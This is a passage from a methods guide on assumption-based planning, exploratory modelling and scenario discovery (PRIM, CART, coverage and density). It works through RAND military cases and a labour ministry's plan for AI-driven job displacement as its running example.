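| Assumption | What could overturn it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 4% are out of work at once (stated) | AI displaces people faster, or they take longer to find work | More than 3% are in the plan | Reward firms that move staff to new roles instead of laying them off | Pay colleges for an option on extra places |
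| People find new work within a year (stated) | Growing occupations require licences that take longer to earn | More than two-thirds of an intake are still looking after six months | Agree shorter courses with licensing bodies | Run a small two-year course that could expand |
| Job losses appear as layoffs (unstated) | Employers stop hiring instead | First-job starts fall 10% in industries that use AI heavily, but not elsewhere | Pay part of first-time employees' wages | Draft an entry rule for people with no previous job, and test payments to them |
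| Job losses come steadily (unstated) | Many large employers adopt similar AI systems in the same year | Announced layoffs for the next quarter exceed what the payment system can handle | Require longer notice of mass layoffs | Build the backup payment system |
| The payroll tax covers the cost (a result of the plan itself) | Total wages fall | Receipts are 5% below budget for two quarters | Extend the tax to profits | Obtain legal authority to borrow |

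The assumption that people find work within a year looks doubtful. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 6 to 16 million US workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification.

Doubling the plan, as some ministry officials want, would not help graduates whom the entry rule excludes, and it would deepen any shortfall in the payroll tax. To decide which hedges are worth buying, the ministry still has to go beyond the table and compare the probability of each failure with the hedge's break-even figure.

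### Army 21

Army 21 shows how much work the steps take. The RAND team examined a draft of future Army doctrine, AirLand Battle-Future, as it stood in September 1990. They read the documents and interviewed the officers who had written them. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One implicit assumption was that the US would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons.

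To find events that could overturn these assumptions, the team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Sixteen people at RAND took part, nearly half of them serving officers, and 14 finished. To stop them from extrapolating from the news, the team asked each to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out the Army's role in it. The questions showed which changes the experts thought both possible and important.

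The team then compared the questions with the assumptions and chose four pairs to develop.

| Assumption | Question that pointed to a threat |
|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining stability around the world | Is the US still the world's policeman? |
| The US will at least match others in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any country have forces that could threaten the US? |
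| The new doctrine will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? |
| US long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons or propulsion? |

At a three-day workshop, Army participants explored a world for each pair. In the world where US long-range weapons no longer worked, signposts were fairly easy to find, because another country would first demonstrate a defence against precision weapons or stealth and later put it into service. The usual delay between the two gave a rough timetable. A defence could still appear first in battle, as anti-tank weapons did by surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, so the group concluded that some hedging had to start at once. The main shaping action was spending enough on research to keep the weapons effective. Dewar later reported that the Army changed the doctrine to address explicitly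 the importance of keeping its lead.

The world in which the United Nations replaced the US as policeman was harder to work with because the group found no single event that would show it was arriving. Even several UN interventions in a row might prove little, so somebody would have to weigh cases for and against. The group still redesigned the Army for this world, with a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home, and a full-time element to train the reserve. Participants preferred this world to the present one, so they looked for shaping actions that would help bring it about. Dewar and colleagues describe the redesign but don't list the hedging actions that came out of it.

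The exercise depended heavily on who took part. All the Delphi experts worked at one institution, and the team admits that it had no systematic procedure for matching the experts' questions to assumptions. A UN strong enough to take over from the US also looks like an idea of the early 1990s, so the experts probably relied on the ideas of their own time more than the team had hoped, even when they imagined having slept for 30 years.

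### Force XXI and unfinished plans

In 1995 a general on the Army staff asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early 21st century. The plan was unfinished, and the Army had not yet decided what to do about many of its statements about the future. Until an action is chosen, nobody can tell whether an assumption is load-bearing. For example, the main document stated that peacekeeping and other operations short of war would need a lot of troops. If the Army did nothing about this, it would be relying on the assumption that it already had enough troops, but if it reorganised to provide more, little would depend on that assumption.

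So Dewar, Isaacson and Leed added a "Step 0", in which they took the plan apart and reconnected it with "therefores". They identified 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions and sent them to 36 Army planning units, of which 30 replied. Thirteen assumptions stood out as the most important and vulnerable. The team did only the first two steps and left the rest to the Army's planners.

The replies showed that the biggest weakness was operations other than war, where the enemy might have no obvious centre to attack and more technology might not make up for fewer soldiers. The Army already knew about this problem but had not agreed on a solution. The planners also widely rejected a statement that Asia would require the most attention. Within ten years the Army was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, which are both in Asia, though perhaps not in the part the statement's author had in mind. A survey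 of planners is useful for learning what an organisation believes, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### How the method goes wrong

Some plans are too immature to examine, even after Step 0. RAND once applied the method to an early version of an Army modernisation programme, which ranked everything the Army might want to buy without regard to cost. RAND learned almost nothing, because the Army had not yet given anything up. The programme was ready to examine once budget limits had forced the Army to choose. A national AI strategy that promised more research, more training and more regulation without saying what to cut would be just as hard to examine.

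Planners may leave an assumption off the list for political reasons. AirLand Battle-Future did not discuss whether a separate US Army would still exist in 15 years. For the ministry, the assumption that can't be questioned openly may be that there will be enough jobs for everyone who retrains. According to Irwin and Brown, policymakers are now grappling with the possibility that AI will permanently reduce the demand for workers, but a minister who runs a retraining plan can hardly say so in public. Dewar and colleagues advise reviewing even these assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary. They also say that planners should let the leadership decide whether to drop an important assumption.

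Even well-designed signposts can come too late. In late 2000, RAND analysts told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. He was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished considering it. The ministry's hiring signpost needs two quarters of data, plus time to publish them. By then most of a year's graduates may have failed to find work, which is another reason to start the slow hedges before the signpost appears.

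Planners can also easily find too many assumptions. Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 is clearly too many, and suggest ranking assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it fails. But they warn against cutting the list early. Before 1989, a planner might well have dismissed the possibility that the Soviet threat in Europe would disappear, because it seemed unlikely.

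A long list of plausible failures can also be used to argue for spending on all of them. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a group critical of US defence policy, made this complaint about the wider move towards planning for uncertainty that began at RAND in the late 1980s. It argued that "uncertainty hawks" were using the approach to defend high military budgets without actual threats to justify them. The break-even test gives some protection against this, provided someone is willing to estimate the probabilities.

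If $M$ assumptions could each fail, there are $2^M - 1$ possible combinations of one or more failures, or 8,191 for Force XXI's thirteen assumptions. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering each failure separately unless there is a clear reason to combine some of them. This keeps the work manageable, but it can miss combinations that matter. Suppose that 3% of the workforce lose their jobs each year and take a year to find new ones, so that 3% are out of work at any time. If either the rate of job loss or the time taken to find work rises by 30%, 3.9% are out of work and the ministry's plan still works. If both rise by 30%, about 5.1% are out of work and the plan fails, which officials would miss if they checked one assumption at a time.

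## Building a model to explore many futures

A computer can check thousands of ways a plan's assumptions could fail together, but someone must first express the main assumptions as numbers and decide how they are related.

### The decision comes first

Analysts often build a general model of a system and then look for questions to ask with it. Any model makes some questions easy to ask and others almost impossible, so they tend to study whatever their model handles well. Bankes compared this to looking for a lost coin only where the light is good. He advised analysts to start with the question and build only what they need to answer it.

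The labour ministry is deciding whether to double its plan, which has room for 4% of the workforce at once. Its model therefore has to show when more than 4% would be out of work, but can leave out economic growth and the date of AGI.

Analysts then sort everything relevant to the decision into four groups, labelled XLRM. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, used these groups in a demonstration study of whether the world economy can keep growing without ruining the environment.

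| Group | What it contains | The RAND study | The ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: outside uncertainties | Factors the decision-maker can't control | Growth rates, how fast pollution per unit of output falls, how resilient the environment is | How many jobs AI displaces, how long this takes, how quickly people find new work |
| L: policy levers | Actions the decision-maker could take now | A pollution tax and, later in the study, near-term limits on emissions growth | Number of places, entry rule, length of courses |
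| R: relationships | How the uncertainties and levers produce outcomes | The equations of a simulation called Wonderland | A formula for the share of the workforce out of work |
| M: measures of success | Standards for judging the outcomes | Four indices of income and lifespan, two of which include the environment | People out of work compared with places, cost, people left without income |

The RAND team used four measures because the sides in the debate disagreed about what a good future is, as well as what will happen. A single score would have hidden this disagreement. Two measures covered only developed countries and two covered the whole world. The ministry should likewise report costs separately from the number of people left without income, since a finance official and a trade union would weigh them differently.

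Some factors don't fit into one group. For example, how quickly people find work depends partly on the economy and partly on the ministry's own courses. The ministry can treat the courses as a lever and how quickly people would find work without them as an outside uncertainty. The size of the courses' effect is another uncertainty.

### The ministry's 27 runs

Let $E$ be the share of jobs that AI displaces, $T$ the number of years this takes, and $r$ the yearly rate at which people who are out of work find new jobs. The average search lasts $1/r$ years, so it takes two years if $r$ is 0.5 and six months if $r$ is 2. If $U$ is the share of the workforce displaced and still out of work, it changes at the rate

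$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \frac{E}{T} - rU.$$

The first term is the people losing jobs and the second is the people finding them. $U$ rises until the two are equal, which happens when

$$U \approx \frac{E}{T \times r}.$$

This is a steady-state approximation, so it gives the level at which $U$ settles and ignores how long that takes. Starting from zero, $U$ reaches 92% of that level after five years if $r$ is 0.5, and 99% if $r$ is 1.

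The ministry tries three values of each input, which makes 27 combinations. The table shows the percentage of the workforce out of work in each combination, with values above 4% in bold. These figures are meant to illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

| Jobs displaced ($E$) | Years taken ($T$) | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
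| 10% | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 5 | **12.0** | **6.0** | 3.0 |
| 30% | 10 | **6.0** | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 20 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 5 | **20.0** | **10.0** | **5.0** |
| 50% | 10 | **10.0** | **5.0** | 2.5 |
| 50% | 20 | **5.0** | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The plan fails in nine runs and is exactly at capacity in a tenth. Without the approximation, the same nine runs still fail, passing 4% within the plan's six years, and the tenth peaks at 3.7%.

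### Ranges, samples and history

RAND suggests setting ranges using the views at either end of the debate. If the most sceptical economist whom officials take seriously expects AI to displace 10% of jobs, and the boldest AI researcher expects 50%, the range should run from 10% to 50%. Because the runs then include both views, neither expert can reject the results for leaving theirs out.

A full grid, which tries every combination, soon becomes too large. With three values for each of ten inputs, it needs 59,049 runs, and with twenty inputs about 3.5 billion. Latin hypercube sampling avoids this. Analysts decide how many runs they can do, say 27, and cut each input's range into 27 equal slices. They take one value from every slice, then match the values of different inputs at random. The ministry would then try 27 values of $E$ instead of three. But there is about a one-in-three chance that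 no run would have all three inputs in the worst third of their ranges, a combination that the full grid always includes.

Analysts can also have the computer search for futures in which the plan does badly, or for futures unlike any it has tried. The ministry doesn't need this, because in its formula the share out of work always rises with $E$ and falls with $T$ and $r$, so its lowest and highest values, 0.25% and 20%, must be at corners of the grid. In a more complicated model the outcome may jump at some threshold, and then, as Bankes warned, testing the extremes is not enough.

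Free software can manage the runs. *Contributing to health system resilience during pandemics via purchasing and supply strategies* used one such program, the EMA Workbench, with a model of medical supplies. The model's inputs included uncertainties such as export restrictions and production capacity, and the paper looked for policies that would minimise shortages of protective equipment and ventilators.

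Analysts should discard implausible runs. The RAND team counted a future as plausible if it contradicted no available information, such as accounting rules, physical laws and the familiar pattern in which successful technologies spread. Without such limits, an ensemble would contain every future anyone could describe and would support no conclusion.

The ministry can also check the model against the past. Suppose that 2% of the ministry's workforce lost their jobs to automation and trade each year for the last decade, and the number of people out of work stayed level. If a version of the model, given those job losses, shows a number that keeps growing, the ministry can drop that version. But it shouldn't drop the runs with two-year job searches merely because past searches took one year, since far fewer people were looking for work then.

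### Several small models

In the ministry's formula, $r$ stays the same however many people are looking for work. A rival model might assume that employers can hire displaced people only up to a limit, say 3% of the workforce a year. The two models give the same result as long as AI displaces no more than 3% a year. Above that, the number out of work keeps growing under the rival model. If AI displaces half of all jobs over ten years and $r$ is 2, 2.5% of the workforce is out of work under the ministry's formula, compared with nearly 13% under the rival model by the end of the plan.

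Under the rival model, the plan fails in 11 of the 27 combinations. Both additional failures occur at $r = 2$, where quick job searches saved the plan in the first model. The choice of model therefore affects policy. Faster retraining helps in the first model, but in the rival model it can't help once employers have reached their limit, so the ministry would have to get more jobs created.

A hiring limit of 1% a year would fail the test against history, since 2% lost their jobs each year and the number out of work did not grow. A limit of 3% passes, because displacement has never been high enough to reach it. The ministry has no data to distinguish the two models, so it should keep both.

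Keeping them separate, as Bankes advised for rival theories, also makes it easier to see which assumption produced a result. But he didn't want a separate model for every question, because building them all would take too much work.

He also recommended adding detail only where a coarse model shows that it matters. In the ministry's first model, lowering $r$ from 2 to 0.5 raises the number of failures from one to five, so it would be worth studying job searches more closely, by occupation and licence. Bennett, Bankes and Brooks (1997) gave similar advice about choosing a mix of weapons. They found that improving the model or the data alone could be inefficient and still not solve the problem.

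Sometimes the small models already exist. In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes describes a carmaker choosing between six new product programmes, a decision worth a billion dollars. Program 2 was best on the company's standard assumptions, but supporters of the others could easily describe plausible futures in which theirs would win. Analysts combined the departments' separate models of demand, factory capacity and finance into one model that could simulate a future from any list of assumptions. They could include wide ranges for poorly understood factors because they weren't trying to predict. Bankes reports that engineers, marketers and finance staff had productive arguments over the charts, though his own company made the software.

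### What the runs can show

A run can refute a general claim. If an official says the plan is safe as long as AI displaces no more than 30% of jobs, the run in which AI displaces 30% over ten years and job searches take two years is a counterexample, because it leaves 6% out of work. The official would have to argue that this run is implausible, which at least moves the discussion to how long job searches might take.

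Analysts can also look for a claim that holds in every run. In both of the ministry's models, the plan copes whenever AI displaces 10% of jobs over five years or more. The RAND team reasoned that if an ensemble is diverse enough to contain something close to the actual future, whatever is true of every run will be true of that future. Nobody can be sure that an ensemble is diverse enough, so the team called such arguments inductive and wanted people to keep searching for a run that contradicts the claim.

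As with the combat simulation JANUS, it helps to know which way the model errs. The ministry's first model assumes that job losses come steadily and that employers can always hire more people. Both assumptions favour the plan, so the plan's failure in this model is stronger evidence than its success. A failure still isn't conclusive, because the model also assumes that everyone out of work wants a place, which makes the plan look worse than it is.

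Bankes suggested sorting the worst cases into types as well. People who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on which kind of disaster they are least willing to risk.

### Running a published AI model this way

Forecasters usually give each uncertain input a probability distribution, run the model many times on random draws, and report the median. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) works like this. It extrapolates METR's task lengths to estimate when AI could do all of an AI company's coding, then estimates how quickly AI could take over the rest of the research. The project says that some of the input values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

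To explore with this model, the ministry could keep the code, replace each guessed distribution with a range, and sample evenly across the ranges. It would have to drop runs that don't match METR's measurements so far. It would also have to link what AI can do to how many people employers replace, since it needs values for $E$ and $T$. An economic model, such as the scenario model by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, would be a closer starting point for modelling that replacement.

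With ranges as inputs, the model produces results of the form "if these inputs have these values, this follows", and no longer gives a meaningful median date. Sampling from ranges also makes rare combinations of inputs appear more often. Suppose that three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of an extreme value. All three are extreme in only one draw in 8,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably miss that case. If the extreme values take up a fifth of each range, sampling evenly across the ranges includes it about once in 125 runs.

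But the new ensemble doesn't show that the combination is rare, so if the 5% figures rest on good evidence, the analyst has discarded that evidence. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses probabilities for only some of the uncertainties in its models of climate and the economy. Within each model structure, it averages over the inputs that have accepted distributions, but it lists the rival structures separately because there is no strong consensus on their probabilities. An analyst using an AI model could similarly keep a distribution for the growth of computing power, where records are good, and use a range for how well AI will choose which experiments to run.

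### How an ensemble can mislead

If the ranges are too narrow, a plan can look safe when it isn't. If the ministry had tried only 10% and 30% for $E$, 10 and 20 years for $T$, and 1 and 2 for $r$, its plan would have passed all eight runs. All of these values seem reasonable, and most are in the middle of someone's forecast.

Wide ranges don't help if the model's structure is wrong. Both of the ministry's models assume that job losses come steadily. In the first model, displacing 30% of jobs over ten years, with one-year searches, leaves 3% of the workforce out of work. If half of those losses came in a single year, about 10% would be out of work at the end of that year. The ministry couldn't discover this by varying $E$, $T$ and $r$, because the equation itself assumes steady losses.

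When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, changes in how it modelled the automation of research were the main reason that its median date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later. The improvements to the model shifted the project's views more than new evidence had. (It has since moved its dates much earlier.)

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much can depend on the form of one equation. Many models of AI improving itself assume that capability $A$ grows according to

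$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p.$$

If $p$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $p$ is greater than 1, capability in the model reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects that something would stop the real process first. Within this family of equations, all growth faster than exponential ends that way. But capability could grow according to $dA/dt = A \ln A$, which is also faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

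Data might not distinguish between the growth equations $dA/dt = A \ln A$ and $dA/dt = 0.5A^{1.69}$. Suppose capability grows at 100% a year when it stands at 2.7 units and 200% a year when it stands at 7.4. Both equations fit these measurements, and they take 0.69 and 0.72 years respectively to go from 2.7 to 7.4 units, a difference that real data would hardly reveal. Yet 1.44 years after the start, the second has reached infinity and the first only 69 units. Varying $k$ and $p$ in $dA/dt = kA^p$, however widely, would never generate the first path.

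Ord also points out that these equations leave out the time it takes to use one AI system to build the next. If that time can't shrink towards zero, capability can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. An exploratory version of such a model should therefore include structures with and without a minimum building time.

Even a model that offers alternative structures may keep one assumption fixed in all of them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, can use several curves for how computing power translates into automated tasks. The imaginary planner who decides how much to invest in AI is then unsure which curve is right, but the true curve always ends in full automation. A user who thinks that AI will never be able to do more than half of all tasks would have to change the model to see what follows.

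Inputs may also depend on each other. In one of the ministry's runs, AI displaces half of all jobs in five years while people find new work in six months on average. That may be impossible, since AI would be taking many of the jobs they were looking for. The ministry could delete such runs, but that would mean making assumptions about the economy that could be wrong. For example, rapid automation might come with an investment boom that creates jobs unusually fast. It is safer to write the dependence into a rival model, as with the hiring limit, and compare the results.

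The share of runs in which the plan fails depends on which values the modeller chooses to test, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to read it as a probability. The plan fails in 9 of 27 runs, or 33%, and doubling it is worthwhile if the chance of exceeding 4% is above 30%. An official who took the 33% as that chance would conclude that the ministry should double the plan. If a colleague then added 5% as a fourth value for $E$, there would be nine more runs, and the plan would pass all of them. It would now fail in 9 of 36 runs, or 25%, and the official would conclude that the ministry should not double it, although nobody had learned anything about AI or the economy.

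A count of runs can be treated as a probability only if there is reason to think all the runs are equally likely. Lempert, Popper and Bankes thought probabilities were more useful late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties still mattered.

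## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

The labour ministry's plan fails in nine of its 27 model runs. The ministry can learn from what these failures have in common, and an official could look for the pattern by eye in so few runs. When there are thousands of runs and twenty inputs, analysts use scenario discovery, a computer search for the few conditions that best distinguish the futures in which a plan fails.

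RAND researchers developed the method in the 2000s, and Bryant and Lempert set out the usual version in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Uncertain Futures, an online guide, divides it into three steps. Analysts run a model of the plan under many assumptions and choose a threshold that separates failures from successes. An algorithm then proposes descriptions of the conditions under which the plan fails. The users check them and pick the ones worth planning for.

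### Coverage, density and interpretability

Each description is a set of limits on the model's inputs, such as "AI displaces at least 30% of jobs within ten years". Analysts call it a box, because limits on two inputs mark out a rectangle on a chart. They judge a box by three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that the box captures.
- Density is the share of the runs in the box that are failures.
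- Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use the description.

In twelve of the ministry's runs, at least 30% of jobs are displaced within ten years, and the plan fails in eight of those twelve. Coverage is 8/9, or 89%, and density is 8/12, or 67%. Adding a second condition, a re-employment rate of at most 1 a year (an average job search of a year or more), leaves eight runs, seven of which fail. Coverage falls to 78% and density rises to 88%.

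Officials choosing what to monitor should probably care more about coverage, because if it is low, the plan can fail in many ways that the description leaves out. Density should matter more to officials about to pay for an expensive hedge, since low density means the ministry would prepare for many futures in which its plan would have worked. Like any other count of runs, density is not a probability of failure.

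Interpretability has no agreed measure. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) lists several proxies, such as the number of inputs a box limits and the number of separate boxes.

Improving a box on one measure usually makes it worse on another. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) gives an example from 384 runs of a model of US energy technology, which were used to find the conditions that would make it very expensive to stabilise greenhouse gases at a given level. A box with one condition, poor progress in carbon capture, had 100% coverage but only 40% density. Adding poor progress in transport technology gave 81% coverage and 65% density. Adding a third condition, on buildings, gave 58% coverage and 94% density.

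### Peeling away the successes

Most analysts find their boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* as a general tool for searching databases. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each input, consider cutting a thin slice off the top or the bottom of its range.
3. Remove the slice whose removal most raises density.
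4. Repeat until few runs are left, keeping a record of every box along the way.
5. Choose one of the recorded boxes.

The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, often 5–10% of the remaining runs, so one poor cut does little harm. After peeling, the algorithm may try pasting slices back on. The ministry has only three values for each input, so its slices are much thicker.

| Box after each peel | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
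|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 27 | 9 | 100% | 33% |
| At least 30% of jobs displaced | 18 | 9 | 100% | 50% |
| … within ten years | 12 | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| … and a re-employment rate of at most 1 | 8 | 7 | 78% | 88% |
| … and at least 50% of jobs displaced | 4 | 4 | 44% | 100% |

At the second peel, three slices tie. Density rises from 50% to 67% if the algorithm removes the runs in which displacement takes 20 years, those in which people find work fastest, or those in which AI displaces 30% of jobs. The last of these cuts is the most wasteful, because it discards nine runs instead of six. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, recommend scoring each slice by

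$$\frac{\text{density after} - \text{density before}}{\text{number of runs removed}},$$

which rules that cut out. In their tests, this score made little difference when all the inputs were plain numbers. It gave clearly better boxes for a model of European energy that mixed numbers with categories, where a single slice can be very large.

The other two slices remain tied, because the ministry's formula treats the years taken and the re-employment rate the same way. If the algorithm broke the tie the other way, the box with two conditions would be "at least 30% of jobs displaced, and job searches of a year or more", with the same coverage and density. Analysts would then monitor job searches instead of how fast firms adopt AI. They should therefore look at the cuts that scored as well or nearly as well as the one the algorithm made.

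The analyst has to choose where to stop peeling. Kwakkel (2018) notes in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* that PRIM maximises only density, and that analysts consider coverage and interpretability when they choose a box from the record. Plotting each box's coverage against its density shows the trade-off between them. The ministry might choose the box with three conditions, since the next peel would remove three failures and only one success.

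### The standard test case

Bryant and Lempert used the method to find the conditions under which a proposal for the US to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025 would cost too much. Their data, which others now use to test software, contain 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs, and costs are unacceptably high in 89 of them.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis. The peeling ends at a box of 45 runs that are all failures, but it limits six inputs and captures only half of the failures. Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial goes back to an earlier box with four conditions, 75% coverage and 77% density. Three of the conditions are that cheap biomass is scarce, further biomass is expensive, and demand for transport falls little when prices rise. The fourth excludes only the lowest production costs for biofuel. Dropping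 it raises coverage to 76% and lowers density to 72%.

Three of the nine inputs are enough to describe about three-quarters of the failures, and the plan fails in 72% of the runs in the box, compared with 10% of all runs. The other 21 failures remain unexplained, because a search of the remaining runs found no second box that met the tutorial's standard.

### Classification trees

The main alternative is a classification tree, usually built with the CART algorithm. The algorithm splits all the runs in two at whichever value of one input best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again. The resulting boxes together contain every run. This method needs less judgement from the user, but it is greedy, meaning it makes the best immediate split even if a different one would lead to a simpler description.

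Trees also tend to produce too many boxes. A tree that sorts all 27 of the ministry's runs correctly needs five boxes to hold nine failures. Analysts can stop the splitting earlier, as the EMA Workbench tutorial does by requiring at least 5% of the runs in each box. Its tree still divides the biofuel data into eight boxes, and the best has 61% coverage and 64% density. The tree never uses the supply of cheap biomass, one of the three conditions in the PRIM box.

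ter Horst and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data, where they knew the true shape of the failure region. They also tried a tree that can make slanted cuts.

| True shape | Method | Boxes or regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| | Tree with slanted cuts | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
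| | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| | Tree with slanted cuts | 1 | 88% | 79% |

No method is best on both coverage and density, and the slanted cuts are hard to describe because each combines several inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice, but they tried only two shapes and picked the PRIM boxes by hand, so the evidence is modest. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found that neither method was clearly better and suggest using both, which takes little extra work once the runs exist.

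### From a box to a scenario

A box becomes a scenario when someone puts it into words. The ministry's might read as follows:

In the *fast loss, slow return* scenario, AI displaces at least three in ten jobs within ten years. People who lose their jobs search for a year or more on average, because the growing occupations require licences they don't have. The plan runs out of places, and later applicants have no income.

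The numbers come from the box, but the licences are the writer's explanation and need separate evidence. Lempert reports a similar scenario, which analysts named "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling", from a water agency in Southern California. Under its plan, the agency ran short of water if rainfall fell by at least 10%, the ground captured at least 3% less of it, and a recycling programme missed its targets.

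Most scenario planners choose the important conditions before they have any results. In the method associated with Shell, they list the forces that could affect a decision and often pick the two that seem most important and uncertain. Combining two possible values of each force gives four scenarios. For example, the ministry might combine the share of jobs displaced (10% or 50%) with the time this takes (five or 20 years), while assuming in all four scenarios that a job search takes one year.

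| | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of jobs displaced | 2% out of work | 0.5% out of work |
| 50% of jobs displaced | 10% out of work | 2.5% out of work |

The plan can fail even when displacement is slow. If job searches take two years, displacing half of all jobs over 20 years leaves 5% out of work, and the plan fails. The four stories don't include this case because job searches take the same time in all of them. Since the plan fails in only one story, officials might wrongly conclude that they are safe as long as displacement is slow. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen argue more generally that planners who narrow the list of drivers at the start can miss important combinations. Scenario discovery varies all the inputs first and narrows the list afterwards.

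People can also interpret the chosen drivers differently. Lempert cites a study of a government exercise in which participants split into three groups with contradictory interpretations of the two axes, and each group published its own report. Numerical limits leave less room for such disagreement. When RAND used scenario discovery to study US terrorism insurance, opponents of the bill it favoured called the analysis "insidious" but did not dispute its choice of scenarios. This is one anecdote from Lempert, who helped develop the method and accepts that his claims need more rigorous testing.

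Crossing two drivers has the advantage of needing no model, and the stories can include an election or a war, which the ministry's formula leaves out. The stories may also remain useful when the plan changes, whereas a discovered scenario applies only to the plan it was found for. For example, if the ministry had room for 8% of the workforce, only four of the 27 runs would fail, and it would have to search for a new box.

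### Checking the box

The failure threshold is partly a choice. If the ministry could stretch its plan to 5% in an emergency, only six runs would count as failures. The box with three conditions would then capture all of them, but its density would fall from 88% to 75%. Analysts should repeat the search with several thresholds to see whether the same conditions keep appearing.

A threshold can also lump together failures that need different responses. A run with 5% out of work and one with 20% both count as failures, though a few extra places would fix only the first. In *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, Steinmann (2018) proposes grouping runs by how the outcome changes over time, then looking for the conditions behind each group. The ministry could use this to separate a sudden wave of layoffs from a slow rise in unemployment, if its model allowed for both.

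The search can also overfit, because an algorithm that keeps peeling will eventually fit accidents of the sample. Bryant and Lempert used two checks for this. The first, a resampling test, repeats the search on random samples of the runs. The EMA Workbench tutorial ran this test on the biofuel data with ten repetitions. The three main conditions appeared every time and the limit on production cost appeared nine times. Two other inputs appeared only twice, so a box that relied on them would be suspect.

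The second check estimates how easily chance could explain the effect of a condition. Without the re-employment condition, two-thirds of the runs in the ministry's box fail. With it, seven out of eight do. If each of eight runs had a two-thirds chance of failing, the probability of at least seven failures would be

$$8 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^7 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^8 \approx 20\%.$$

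The ministry would drop the condition under the usual 5% standard, but it knows from its own formula that re-employment matters. The result mainly shows that 27 runs are too few for the test. In the biofuel data, the corresponding figure is 16% for production cost and less than one in 100,000 for each of the other three conditions. The tutorial therefore drops production cost, which adds very little even though it appeared in nine of the ten repeats.

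Sparse samples make both checks less reliable. In *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) use the rule of thumb that $n^{1/k}$ should be at least 1.5 to 3, where $n$ is the number of runs and $k$ the number of inputs. The value is 2.1 for the biofuel data and 3 for the ministry's grid. With twenty inputs, reaching even 1.5 takes more than 3,300 runs. Torres Lahoz and colleagues also suggest placing new runs near the edges of a box, where extra information is most useful.

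Some failure regions don't fit well in a box. The ministry's plan fails when $E/(T \times r)$ is above 4%. The boundary of that region is curved, so any box will miss some failures or include some successes. Combining inputs can help. If the ministry replaces jobs displaced and years taken with the share of jobs displaced per year, the box "at least 2.5% a year, and a re-employment rate of at most 1" has 89% coverage and 80% density. The earlier box with two conditions had the same coverage but only 67% density. An algorithm can look for such combinations by rotating the axes, but the results may be hard to explain. A combination that already has a meaning, such as a yearly rate, is easier to use.

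Failures may also lie in separate regions. The usual remedy is to set aside the runs in the first box and search the rest again. The ministry's box with three conditions misses two failures, one in which AI displaces half of all jobs very quickly and people find new work fast, and one in which it does so slowly and people take two years to find work. The two failures share only the number of jobs displaced. A second box, "half of all jobs displaced", holds five of the remaining runs, including both failures, so its density is just 40%. Listing the two failures as exceptions may be clearer than adding this box.

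These checks can't show that the model is right. Under the ministry's rival model, in which employers can hire only 3% of the workforce a year, the plan fails in 11 runs. The condition "at least 30% of jobs displaced within ten years" then has 91% coverage and 83% density. Adding the re-employment condition raises density only to 88% and cuts coverage to 64%. Slow re-employment therefore hardly matters under the rival model, although it belongs in the scenario under the other one. Before the ministry spends heavily on faster job searches, it should find out how many people employers could hire.

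## Comparing strategies and deciding when to change course

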